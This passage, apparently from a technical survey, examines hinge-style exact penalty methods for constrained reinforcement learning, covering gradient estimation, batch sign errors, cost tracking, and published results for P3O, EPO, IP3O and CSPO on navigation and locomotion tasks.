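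Longer episodes don't necessarily remove the difference. Mutti and colleagues suggested that it fades when episodes never end, but *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) gives a counterexample. An agent chooses one of two states at the start and then stays there forever. Each episode visits only one of the states, however long it runs, while the average over many episodes includes both.

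### Expected future cost from each state

A hinge can also apply to the expected future cost from each state the agent visits. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a software package for safe autonomous driving, does this in a method called Exact Penalty Optimization (EPO). A critic estimates the discounted future cost from a state under the current policy. EPO subtracts κ times the amount by which that estimate exceeds a limit, averaged over states from stored experience.

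Limiting the expected future cost from each state is stricter than limiting its average over starting states. Suppose half the episodes start in a state with an expected future cost of 0 and half in one with 20. The average is 10, so the exact penalty is zero under a budget of 10, but a hinge at each starting state gives an average excess of 5. The limit is also the same throughout an episode, so an agent that has already incurred a high cost is allowed as much expected future cost as one that has incurred none.

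No per-step reward can replace this penalty in general. The one-step fast/slow problem has only one state, and its expected future cost is p, so the state-wise hinge equals the exact penalty there.

The tests used κ = 5 and five runs per method. In a task with a speed limit, EPO had the highest reward (685) and the lowest cost per episode (5.4) of the five safe methods. An adaptive Lagrangian method had a reward of 566 and a cost of 7.3. In a driving simulator, EPO reached its destination in 73 per cent of episodes, with a cost of 4.3. Feasible Actor-Critic, which learns a separate multiplier for each state, had a lower cost (3.3) but succeeded in only 68 per cent of episodes. Larger values of κ gave nearly identical learning curves, but a value that was too small could leave the cost high.

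The limit in these tests was 0.1, because the aim was to avoid unsafe steps altogether. The choice of hinge matters much less when the limit is near zero. With nonnegative costs and a limit of exactly zero, a hinge on steps, episodes, batches or expected cost gives the same undiscounted penalty, κ times the expected cost. The strong results for EPO are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on problems with a substantial budget.

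### When to limit each episode

An average limit suits costs that one episode can offset for another, such as electricity drawn from a shared allowance. It doesn't suit an electric car that must reach a charging station, an example Jiang and colleagues use for worst-case limits. Charge left over from one trip doesn't help a driver stranded on another. Sootla and colleagues make the same case for landing a plane and keeping a car in its lane, where being safe on average can still be catastrophic.

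*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 in each of the others. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but the cost of its worst tenth of episodes is four times the budget. The episode hinge does penalize this policy, because the expected excess is 0.1 × 75 = 7.5. The hinge also limits the tail, since the average cost of the worst tenth can't exceed the budget plus ten times the expected excess. Here that bound is 25 + 75 = 100, which equals the tail cost.

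They then measured five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the ordinary limit on mean cost, so the mean was enough to show they were unsafe. The exception was Constrained Policy Optimization on one task, which met the limit with a mean cost of 19 but had a tail cost of 139. Its return was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best methods.

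Changing the objective doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint, including one that records the remaining budget in the state, on a navigation task with many hazards. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero while the tail cost stayed above about 130. On two simulated locomotion tasks, however, several methods brought the tail within budget and kept a high return, including a Lagrangian method that still constrained expected cost but trained with a lower budget. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that whether the tail can be controlled depends on whether the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding, which were common in locomotion and rare in navigation.

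## The policy gradient needs its own estimate of expected cost

A policy-gradient algorithm repeatedly changes the policy's parameters θ by a small step in the direction that raises the objective fastest, which it estimates from sampled episodes. With a fixed cost weight, a single episode gives an unbiased estimate of that direction, so the algorithm doesn't need to estimate the policy's expected cost, J_C. But under the exact penalty, the direction depends on whether J_C is above or below the budget, which the algorithm can't determine from one episode.

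### One episode is enough for a fixed weight

Let R(τ) be the discounted total reward of an episode τ, so that J_R = Σ_τ Pr(τ|θ) · R(τ). A change in θ alters how often each episode occurs but not the reward it contains, so

∇J_R = Σ_τ R(τ) · ∇Pr(τ|θ).

Sampling can only estimate averages, and this sum isn't one yet. The rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇Pr = Pr · ∇log Pr, turns it into one:

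∇J_R = Σ_τ Pr(τ|θ) · R(τ) · ∇log Pr(τ|θ) = E[R(τ) · ∇log Pr(τ|θ)].

The probability of an episode is a product of the starting probability, the action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum, in which only the action probabilities depend on θ. That leaves

∇log Pr(τ|θ) = Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t),

which the agent can compute without knowing how the environment works. Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal (2021), in *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm*, go through these steps. They add that the average stays the same if each action gets no credit for rewards that came before it, which leads back to the usual formula with Q(s, a).

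For the reward r − λc, the same derivation applies with R(τ) − λC(τ) in place of R(τ), where C(τ) is the episode's total cost:

∇(J_R − λJ_C) = E[(R(τ) − λC(τ)) · Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)].

Every term inside the expectation comes from one episode, and J_C doesn't appear. In the one-step example with λ = 2 and p itself as the parameter, a fast episode contributes (3 − 2)/p and a slow one contributes 0. Fast episodes occur with probability p, so the average is 1, which is the slope of (3 − λ)p. A single estimate is noisy (at p = 0.4 it is either 2.5 or 0), but the errors average out over many updates.

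### The gradient of the hinge

The hinge has slope 0 below the budget and slope 1 above it. By the chain rule, the gradient of J_R − κ[J_C − d]+ is therefore

- ∇J_R if J_C < d,
- ∇J_R − κ∇J_C if J_C > d.

At J_C = d the objective has a kink, so it has no single slope there. Any direction ∇J_R − g∇J_C with g between 0 and κ is a subgradient, which replaces the gradient at a kink. In the one-step example with κ = 5, these directions have slopes from 3 down to −2. The slope is zero when g equals the optimal multiplier, λ* = 3, so the multiplier is still present as the factor that balances reward against cost at the kink.

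An algorithm that only checks whether the policy is over budget uses 0 or 5 for this factor, never 3, so with a constant step size the policy's expected cost keeps moving back and forth across the budget. Updates that start under budget raise p and updates that start over budget lower it, with the sizes of the changes in the ratio 3 to 2. The changes cancel if 60 per cent of the updates start over budget, and the factor then averages 0.6 × 5 = 3.

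Both cases of the gradient are ordinary policy gradients, the first for the reward r and the second for r − κc. Each update therefore follows a per-step reward, but one that depends on the current policy:

r_π(s, a) = r(s, a) − κc(s, a) if J_C(π) > d, and r(s, a) if J_C(π) < d.

The impossibility results don't apply to this reward, because it changes with the policy. In the one-step example with κ = 5, the policy reaches p = 0.4 only because the reward switches between r, which favours "always fast", and r − 5c, which favours "always slow".

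The switch also affects every state at once, so in the two-decision problem the right choice at the second step depends on the policy's probabilities at the first.

### The same gradient for other objectives

The switching reward is a case of a general rule, which *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) derives for any differentiable function of the occupancy measure. The gradient of such a function equals the ordinary policy gradient when the reward is the function's derivative with respect to each visit count, evaluated at the current policy's counts. If the function is linear, this derivative is the same for every policy, so the ordinary policy gradient needs no estimate of the visit counts. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) stress in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* that for a nonlinear function, this "pseudoreward"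 depends on an unknown occupancy measure.

Estimates of a whole occupancy measure converge slowly when there are many states, so Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on the variational policy gradient, avoid estimating it. They compute the gradient by solving a game in which one side chooses a reward for every state and action. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues instead fit a parametric model, such as a neural network, to the states that the policy visits. They point out that the usual methods for training critics don't carry over easily. The equation for a value function relates each state to the next one, while the equation for visit counts relates each state to those before it.

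The exact penalty is one of the easy cases because its derivative depends on the visit counts only through J_C. The algorithm therefore has to estimate only one number, however many states there are, and only precisely enough to determine whether J_C is above or below the budget.

### Two critics and a switch

The penalty for an action depends on what the policy does everywhere else, but in the gradient formula this dependence enters only through whether the policy's expected cumulative cost exceeds the limit. The remaining terms are sums over time steps, so critics can learn them.

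In safe reinforcement learning, one critic usually estimates the future reward from each state and another estimates the future cost, according to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their estimates give each action a reward advantage A_R and a cost advantage A_C, which measure how much more reward or cost the action brings than the policy's average in that state. Under the exact penalty, an action's credit is A_R while the policy is under budget and A_R − κA_C while it is over. *CSPO* describes how P3O, an algorithm built on the exact penalty, keeps the two advantages separate in this way.

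A single critic trained on the combined signal would learn the value of r during one phase and of r − κc during the next. In the one-step example at p = 0.4 with κ = 5, these values are 1.2 and −0.8, so the critic is wrong by 2 when the switch flips, although the policy has barely moved. In a longer problem, the error in each state is κ times the expected future cost from there, so it is larger in risky states than in safe ones. The error adds noise if the algorithm only uses the critic as a baseline, an average subtracted from sampled returns, but it biases the comparison between a risky route and a safe one if the critic's estimates replace the rewards still to come. Near the budget, the switch may flip every few updates, so the critic might never have time to correct the error.

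With two critics, a flip changes only the coefficient on the second one. Each critic still has to track the changing policy, but not the penalty. Some Lagrangian methods also use separate critics, to handle a milder version of this problem. RCPO (Tessler and colleagues) instead trains one critic on r − λc and relies on λ changing more slowly than the critic learns. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use separate critics because their λ can change rapidly in response to violations. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also gives each constraint its own critic, so that adjusting a multiplier doesn't abruptly rescale what the critics have to learn. The case for separate critics is stronger with the exact penalty, because its coefficient jumps by κ, whereas a multiplier usually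 changes by a small amount per update.

The cost critic could also estimate J_C, since J_C is the expected future cost averaged over starting states. That estimate is less noisy than the average cost of a few episodes, but any systematic error in the critic shifts the enforced budget by the same amount. If the critic's estimate is 0.02 too low, the algorithm enforces a budget of 0.42 instead of 0.4.

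Old data are another source of error. Many algorithms store experience and train on it repeatedly. This works for critics designed to correct for old data, but the average cost of stored episodes describes earlier policies. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports that a multiplier updated very often using large samples, many of them from earlier policies, overshot badly and had trouble settling. It also reports that freezing the policy to collect fresh episodes made learning much less efficient.

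### How often a batch misreads the sign

Suppose an algorithm runs n episodes, averages their costs and compares the result with the budget. The figures below come from a direct calculation on the one-step example, not from a published experiment.

Each episode has a cost of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the standard error of the average cost over n episodes is √(p(1−p)/n). If the true expected cost is 0.45 and the budget is 0.4, the standard error with 100 episodes is about 0.05, the same size as the violation. By the normal approximation, the batch average then falls within budget about 16 per cent of the time. The exact binomial figure is 18 per cent, because a batch with exactly 40 fast choices counts as within budget. With 400 episodes, the standard error halves and the batch average falls within budget only about 2 per cent of the time.

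Rare, high-cost failures make the test much harder. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, where one episode in ten costs 100 and the rest cost nothing, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. With a budget of 8.5 and a batch of 100 episodes, the violation would go undetected almost a third of the time. Reducing this rate to 2 per cent would take about 1,600 episodes per update.

An occasional wrong update might seem harmless if the errors cancelled, but they don't. Suppose the algorithm uses one batch for the sign and an independent batch for the gradients. The average update is then

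∇J_R − κ · Pr(the batch reads over budget) · ∇J_C.

In the one-step example this is 3 − κ · Pr(over), which vanishes when the chance of reading a violation equals 3/κ. The policy drifts towards the p at which that happens:

| Penalty weight κ | Chance of reading a violation | p with 100 episodes | p with 400 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 25% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
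| 50 | 6% | 0.33 | 0.36 |

With exact knowledge of J_C, every weight above 3 would give p = 0.4. When J_C is estimated from samples, the result depends on the weight again, and the policy goes over budget if the weight is too low or becomes too cautious if it is too high. Only κ = 6, twice the optimal multiplier, gives p = 0.4, and a designer who knew the multiplier could have used it directly. At κ = 12 with 100 episodes, the return is 1.10 instead of 1.20, but that is still far better than the zero return from a fixed cost weight of 12.

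Noise in the cost estimate is also useful, because it makes the average coefficient on cost rise smoothly from 0 to κ as the policy crosses the budget, instead of jumping as it would with a perfect test. However, the algorithm no longer maximises the exact-penalty objective. The policies where it settles are almost the same as the best policies under a hinge penalty on the batch's average cost.

Adaptive multipliers also depend on a measured cost, but their update is linear in it, so overestimates and underestimates cancel over time as long as λ stays above zero. A sign test ignores how far the measured cost is from the budget, so a batch barely over budget triggers the same penalty as one far over.

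### Reusing the batch

*Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* recommends using the same episodes to estimate both the reward and the gradient, which avoids the apparent waste of splitting them into two batches. But this makes the two estimates correlated, so the average of their product isn't the product of their averages.

In the one-step example, each fast episode contributes 1/p to the estimate of ∇J_C and each slow one contributes nothing. The true gradient is 1. At p = 0.4, a batch of 100 with 45 fast choices is over budget and gives a gradient estimate of 1.125. A batch with 35 fast choices is under budget and gives 0.875, but the algorithm ignores that estimate because the penalty is off. The algorithm therefore applies the penalty only when the batch overestimates its gradient, so the penalty's average strength is about 0.55κ instead of 0.5κ. With κ =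 6, this moves the resting point from 0.400 to 0.394. Subtracting the average cost from each episode's cost before computing the gradient, as a critic's baseline does, removes about two thirds of this bias.

The bias from reusing episodes is small compared with the effect of misreading the sign, and splitting the episodes to avoid it leaves fewer for the sign test. With 200 episodes per update and κ = 12, splitting them into two independent halves gives a resting point of 0.367, while using all 200 for both purposes gives 0.374. At κ = 4, the corresponding figures are 0.433 and 0.421. Reuse brings the resting point closer to the budget in both cases because the larger sample makes the sign test more reliable.

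Independence matters more for proofs. Bai and colleagues draw one batch to estimate the expected returns and another for the gradient. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues also draw fresh episodes for the gradient step. Barakat, Fatkhullin and He (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, use only one episode per update. They take the pseudo-reward from the previous update, so the current episode hasn't influenced it. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, use a single batch for both estimates with a squared hinge and bound the resulting bias.

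### Why results for smooth objectives don't carry over

Even with independent batches, the gradient estimate is biased. If the objective is f(J_R, J_C), the gradient depends on the derivative of f at the true expected values, but the algorithm evaluates that derivative at noisy estimates of them. When f is nonlinear, the average of these evaluations differs from the derivative at the true values. Bai and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for n episodes, and that their method gets within ε of the best policy after a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε⁴.

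Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this to about 1/ε², the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. If f is smooth enough, the leading part of the bias cancels without special treatment. Otherwise they use a multi-level estimator. They start with the derivative estimated from one episode, then choose a level q with probability 1/2^q and collect 2^q episodes. They add 2^q times the difference between the estimate from all of these episodes and the estimate from the first half. The factor 2^q cancels the probability of choosing that level, so on average the result equals the estimate from the largest batch allowed. The average number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of that batch's size.

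All these guarantees assume that the derivative of f changes gradually, but the hinge's derivative jumps at the budget. For a smooth f, the difference between the full-batch and half-batch estimates shrinks as the batch grows, which offsets the factor 2^q. With the hinge, if a policy is exactly at the budget, the cost estimates from the full batch and its first half fall on opposite sides of the budget a quarter of the time, however large the batch is. When they do, the difference is κ, which is multiplied by 2^q, so the variance grows in proportion to the largest batch and cancels the saving. This only affects policies near the budget, in a band whose width shrinks as 1/√n, but the constrained optimum is usually there.

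### Tracking the cost across updates

A policy changes little from one update to the next, so earlier batches still carry information about its cost. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) similarly used earlier episodes to penalise policies whose return varied too much from episode to episode. The gradient of the variance contains the expected return multiplied by its own gradient, and a single episode gives no unbiased estimate of that product. The method therefore kept running estimates of the return's mean and variance, and updated them faster than the policy.

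Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints*, do this for the hinge itself. Their problem is more general than a CMDP. They minimise a function F(x) subject to limits h(x) ≤ 0, where the algorithm sees both only through random samples and neither has to be convex or smooth. (They do have to be weakly convex, which means that adding a large enough quadratic term makes them convex.) The method keeps a running estimate u of each constraint's value and updates it by

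u ← (1 − a)u + a · h(x_t; B) + b · [h(x_t; B) − h(x_{t−1}; B)],

where B is the current batch and a and b are constants. The first two terms form a moving average. The last corrects for how much the constraint has changed since the previous step, measured on the same samples so that most of the noise cancels. The switch depends on the sign of u from before the current batch, so the batch that supplies the gradient doesn't also decide whether the penalty is on.

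According to Yang and colleagues, using only the current batch gives no convergence guarantee. The one-step example suggests why, since its resting point stays away from the budget as long as the batch size is fixed. By contrast, the tracked estimate's error tends to zero if a shrinks and the step size shrinks faster than √a. If the policy hardly moves, a moving average with a = 0.1 is as accurate as an estimate from a single batch 19 times as large.

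The guarantee also needs a regularity condition: wherever a constraint is violated, the combined slope of the violated constraints must be at least some δ > 0. At such a point, a penalty with weight κ has a slope of at least κδ, while the objective's slope is at most L. If κδ is greater than L, the two slopes can't cancel, so the algorithm can't converge to a violating point. On the boundary, the valid factor between 0 and κ acts as the Lagrange multiplier.

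The condition excludes the cosine problem of Ramirez and colleagues, because the sine curve is flat at π/2 and no δ works there. Descent gets stuck at that point while violating the limit. Policies can have the same problem. The one-step example satisfies the condition with δ = 1 when p is the parameter, but neural networks usually produce probabilities through a softmax, which makes the slopes of both reward and cost proportional to p(1−p). These slopes vanish as p approaches 1, so a policy that almost always goes fast is far over budget, yet the penalty's gradient barely corrects it. Yang and colleagues suggest requiring the condition only for small violations, starting within the limits and taking careful steps. If p never exceeds 0.5, the softmax version has δ = 0.24 and L = 0.75, and any weight somewhat above 3.1 is enough.

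Under these conditions, the number of updates needed to come within ε of satisfying the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum grows as 1/ε⁶. This rate matches that of the best earlier methods, which had to solve a series of inner problems, but it is still slow, since halving ε multiplies the bound by 64. The bound also grows with the sixth power of the penalty weight κ, so setting κ higher than necessary can greatly increase it. The guarantee applies to a randomly chosen iterate, not the last one, and in a nonconvex problem that iterate may be near only a local optimum.

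Yang and colleagues tested the method on two supervised learning tasks. In the first, a classifier's error rates for two demographic groups had to be within 0.005 of each other at each of seven decision thresholds. On the Adult dataset, the hinge met all the constraints with a weight of 20, whereas a squared hinge needed 800. When the two satisfied the constraints about equally well, the hinge also ranked positive cases above negative ones more accurately. The second task was to improve an image model's recognition of foggy driving scenes without making it worse at five other weather conditions. The hinge needed a weight of 10, and the squared hinge again needed 800. These gaps are consistent with the theory that a squared hinge leaves a violation at every finite weight.

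They also checked a sufficient condition for regularity, which requires a certain measure of the constraints' slopes to be positive. In the weather task, this measure was 24 at the start and 16 at the end. On the Adult data it fell to about 0.0001, which is still positive, but the theorem would then require a weight at least 10,000 times the objective's steepest slope. A weight of 20 worked, so the theorem is little help in choosing the weight.

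The experiments provide less evidence about tracking. The theory calls for a very small a, but both experiments used a = 0.8, which gives the current batch most of the weight. The resulting estimate is about as accurate as one from a single batch one and a half times as large. The comparisons were with a squared hinge and a method with inner loops, so they don't isolate what tracking contributes.

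Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty that neither task has, because the policy generates its own episodes. A classifier's training examples stay the same when its parameters change, so it's easy to evaluate the old and new parameters on the same batch. To estimate the previous policy's expected cost from the current policy's episodes, the algorithm has to weight each episode by its probability under the previous policy divided by its probability under the current one. That ratio is a product over all the steps, so it can become very large in long episodes. Barakat, Fatkhullin and He use such weights in their running estimates, and keep them bounded by making every policy update the same length, whatever the size of the gradient. Their proofs don't cover the hinge because they assume a smooth objective.

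## How published algorithms handle the estimate, and their results

Many practical algorithms avoid such large weights by weighting single actions instead of whole episodes, which introduces some error. Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) does this for the exact penalty. Zhang and colleagues published it in 2022 and, to their knowledge, were the first to use exact penalties for constrained policy optimisation.

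### How P3O estimates the cost

P3O builds on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that takes several gradient steps on each batch of episodes while keeping the new policy close to the one that produced the batch. Each round of P3O has four steps:

1. Run the current policy π_k and record its rewards and costs.
2. Average the costs to estimate J_C(π_k), and use two critics to estimate the advantages A_R and A_C.
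3. Take gradient steps on the penalised objective, stopping early if the policy has moved too far.
4. Refit both critics to the observed rewards and costs.

The average in step 2 describes the old policy, but the hinge needs the expected cost of the new one. A known identity connects them:

J_C(π) = J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1−γ).

Here A_C is the old policy's cost advantage, and the average runs over the states and actions that the new policy visits. P3O applies the hinge to this prediction. After multiplying through by 1−γ and weighting each recorded action by the ratio ρ = π(a|s) / π_k(a|s), the penalty is

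κ · [E[ρ·A_C] + (1−γ)(J_C(π_k) − d)]+.

The measured violation, J_C(π_k) − d, stays the same throughout the round. The other term starts at zero and estimates the change in cost as the policy moves, so the penalty can switch on or off mid-round.

This makes P3O less sensitive to κ than an algorithm that only checks whether each batch is over budget. In the one-step example, suppose the policy starts a round at p = 0.45 and the batch measures its cost correctly. The bracket then equals p − 0.4, so for any κ above 3 the gradient steps bring p down to the target of 0.4 and hold it there. If the batch overstates the cost by 0.03, the target becomes 0.37, and if it understates the cost by 0.03, the target becomes 0.43. These errors average out over many rounds whatever κ is, provided each round has enough gradient steps to reach its target. With very few steps, P3O behaves more like the algorithm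 that only checks whether the batch is over budget.

The prediction has an error of its own in longer problems, because the batch contains the states that the old policy visited. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the objective is at most

(1 + κm) · γε√(2δ) / (1−γ),

where m is the number of constraints, ε is the largest average advantage in any state, and δ measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones. The bound grows with κ, which is a reason not to set the weight far above the multiplier. As a guarantee it is weak. With the settings in their experiments (κ = 20, γ = 0.99 and δ up to 0.01), it allows an error of about 294ε.

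P3O also keeps updates small by clipping ρ to between 0.8 and 1.2, as PPO does. It uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms for the reward, and the larger for the cost. The cost term therefore stops falling once a costly action's probability has dropped by 20 per cent, but rises in proportion to any increase in that probability.

The paper offers two ways to choose κ. One multiplies κ by a constant at every gradient step, up to a cap. The other keeps κ fixed and rescales the advantages to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Rescaling changes the multiplier that κ has to exceed. In the one-step example, the reward advantages are exactly three times the cost advantages, so rescaling makes them equal and lowers that multiplier from 3 to 1. This helps explain how one value of κ can work for tasks with very different rewards.

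It also puts the two terms inside the hinge in different units, because the measured violation isn't rescaled. Starting from p = 0.45, the predicted change in cost is about twice the true change, so the round stops near p = 0.425, halfway to the budget. The remaining violation is measured on the next batch, so the policy still approaches p = 0.4.

Theorem 1 in the paper, which justifies a finite κ, applies to a single update. Its proof assumes a global optimum of the Lagrangian and has a gap when κ equals the multiplier. The proof starts with an over-budget policy that minimises the penalised loss and shows that its loss is no lower than that of the constrained optimum. The proof relies on this being a contradiction, but the two losses can be equal.

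### P3O's results

In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earns reward for running around a large circle, but each step outside a narrow safe zone costs 1. The limit is 50 per episode of 1,000 steps. PointGather is the task with apples and bombs and a limit of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues trained each method five times for ten million steps. They compared P3O with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which replaces the constraint with a linear approximation at each update, with PPO-Lagrangian, which adapts a multiplier, and with FOCOPS, which computes an ideal update and then fits the network to it. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals:

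| Method | AntCircle reward | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather reward | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 ± 11.7 | 46.2 ± 7.5 | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 0.51 ± 0.10 |
| CPO | 214.5 ± 26.3 | 57.7 ± 9.4 | 3.11 ± 0.29 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 ± 52.1 | 27.7 ± 7.3 | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 ± 19.9 | 34.5 ± 11.2 | 3.14 ± 0.79 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |

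P3O had the highest reward on both tasks. On AntCircle, part of its lead over PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS may come from running closer to the cost limit, since their costs were between a third and a half below it. PointGather is a better comparison because all three algorithms finished within 0.02 of the limit. P3O's reward there was still 31 per cent higher than PPO-Lagrangian's. P3O's average cost was slightly over the limit, but by much less than the margin of error.

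The tables include no agents trained on r − λc across a range of fixed weights. PointGather comes close because its reward already subtracts 1 for each bomb, so ordinary PPO trains there with a fixed cost weight of 1. According to Zhang and colleagues, this discouraged the agent from collecting bombs to some extent but left it over the limit. Results from one weight can't show whether a weight of 3 or 10 would have met the limit, or how much reward the agent would have lost. Tessler and colleagues did test several fixed weights, but they compared them with an adapted multiplier rather than an exact penalty.

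With several constraints, P3O adds a separate hinge for each. In a navigation task, the limits were 25 for crossing hazards and 20 for hitting pillars. Agents trained with only one hinge met its limit but exceeded the other, while agents trained with two hinges met both limits. Early in training, the agents exceeded the hazard limit but rarely hit pillars, because they couldn't yet move far enough to reach them, and pillar collisions became a problem only as they got faster. Barrier methods require an agent to start within both limits, but the agents trained with two hinges didn't have to.

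P3O also worked for three agents that had to reach separate destinations without colliding. In further tests on AntCircle, its cost settled close to each limit that Zhang and colleagues tried. They report stable results over a wide range of κ.

### Changing the shape of the penalty

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, object to the hinge's constant slope above the budget and to its kink. (They abbreviate their method to EPO, but it is unrelated to the Exact Penalty Optimization in SafeRL-Kit.) For a policy that is over budget by x, after rescaling, their penalty is

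(1/μ) · (αx + (1−α)x²).

The paper sets α to 1 for violations up to 1/2, to 0.5 for violations between 1/2 and 1, and to 0 for larger ones. The penalty is therefore a plain hinge near the budget and a squared hinge far above it. The paper proves that the plain hinge is exact when 1/μ is strictly greater than the multiplier. The strict inequality avoids the tie in P3O's theorem.

However, the version they trained is no longer exact. To remove the kink, they replace the excess with log(1 + e^x), where x is negative for a policy under budget. This function is close to x for large violations and shrinks gradually towards zero below the budget, so it also penalises policies that are within the limit. They also multiply the weight by e^x, which they treat as a constant when computing the gradient. Without this rescaling, the policy in the one-step example settles at p = 0.4 if 1/μ is 6 but at p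 = 0.07 if it is 10. The shift is about a third of a unit of cost, which would hardly matter with a limit of 25. But their algorithm keeps lowering μ during training, which moves the point where the policy settles further below the budget.

Each method was trained three times on four navigation tasks and four running tasks, all with a cost limit of 25. P3O was slow to reduce its cost when the initial policy was far over the limit, and it performed poorly on a swimming robot. PPO-Lagrangian got more reward than the exterior penalty on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, but its cost fluctuated widely.

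Gao and colleagues attribute P3O's slow recovery to the hinge's constant slope. That explanation is doubtful if the advantages are rescaled as in the original algorithm. In that case, κ = 20 already gives cost about 20 times the weight of reward in the gradient, so a steeper penalty would mostly make the gradient longer and barely change its direction. Common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel changes in length.

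Their ablations, which change one component at a time, are more informative. On one navigation task, the mixed penalty did better than a purely linear or purely quadratic one. Replacing the kinked penalty with the smooth one also made training more stable near the limit.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also remove the kink, but do so by rewarding unused budget. They call the algorithm IP3O. Its penalty is η times the function CELU, which equals x when the policy is over budget by x and

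α(e^(x/α) − 1)

when x is negative. This function levels off at −α, so the agent gets a bonus for the first part of the unused budget and almost nothing for the rest. A fixed cost weight gives a bonus that keeps growing, and the exact penalty gives none.

Their Theorem 1 states that this penalty has the same optimal policies as the constrained problem whenever η is at least the multiplier. The one-step example is a counterexample. With η = 20 and α = 0.1, the best policy is p = 0.21, which returns 0.63 instead of 1.2, because the bonus makes it optimal to stay α·ln(η/λ*) = 0.19 below the budget.

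The proof's mistake is in the case of policies within budget, where η·CELU(x) must be at least λ*x. The proof relies on CELU never falling below −α, but this isn't enough. For x slightly below zero, CELU(x) is almost equal to x, so η·CELU(x) is lower than λ*x whenever η is greater than λ*. According to the paper's appendix, the cost term keeps changing the policy even below the limit, which reduces reward somewhat.

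A margin below the limit may be welcome, because a policy that aims for the limit itself will often land slightly over it. α gives some control over this margin. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the reward but led to frequent violations. CELU approaches the plain hinge as α approaches zero, so this result is also indirect evidence about the exact penalty. The designer could also get a margin by lowering d, which sets the margin directly in units of cost.

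Hazra and colleagues report that P3O earned less reward than their method on running tasks, which they attribute to the sharp change of gradient at the cost limit. They set α to 0.5 for the running tasks, 0.1 for navigation and 1 for a third set. On the navigation tasks, their method often exceeded the limit, though it earned higher rewards. In two driving tasks with ten cars each, their method earned about as much reward as the multi-agent version of P3O.

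### CSPO's criticism of penalty methods

*CSPO* argues more broadly that penalties need carefully tuned and often large weights, that large weights amplify gradient errors, and that penalties ignore how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy's parameters. P3O's own error bound supports the point about gradient errors. The first point applies less well to the hinge. *CSPO* acknowledges that some penalties with a kink are exact at a finite weight, but still concludes that penalty methods often need large weights, which follows only for smooth penalties.

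CSPO responds to the third point by scaling its correction. Suppose the cost is over budget by g and has gradient ∇g with respect to the parameters. A small step Δ changes the cost by about ∇g·Δ, so the shortest step that removes the violation is

Δ = −g∇g / ‖∇g‖²,

which has length g/‖∇g‖. A short step is enough where the cost is steep, and a longer one is necessary where it is flat. In the softmax version of the one-step example, a policy with p = 0.6 is 0.2 over budget and the cost has slope 0.24. The formula gives a step of 0.83, and the step that actually reaches p = 0.4 is 0.81.

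CSPO divides its squared hinge by ‖∇g‖², and a factor α sets what fraction of the violation to correct. The multiplier supplies the remaining weight. Like P3O, CSPO estimates the violation by adding the predicted change in cost to the current policy's measured cost.

The paper compares eleven other methods with CSPO on nine tasks, each with a limit of 25 and five training runs. The table gives return and then cost for six of the tasks, averaged over the middle half of the results from the last 100 epochs:

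| Task | CSPO | Exterior penalty | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232, 24.5 | 2,755, 13.9 | 3,134, 24.3 |
| Humanoid | 6,497, 18.0 | 5,746, 13.1 | 6,415, 25.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008, 15.5 | 2,102, 10.9 | 1,841, 24.6 |
| Hopper | 1,692, 7.1 | 1,340, 12.1 | 607, 22.6 |
| PointGoal | 23.8, 23.7 | 20.2, 24.6 | 21.8, 22.0 |
| PointButton | 10.2, 24.4 | 6.4, 24.3 | 9.1, 24.1 |

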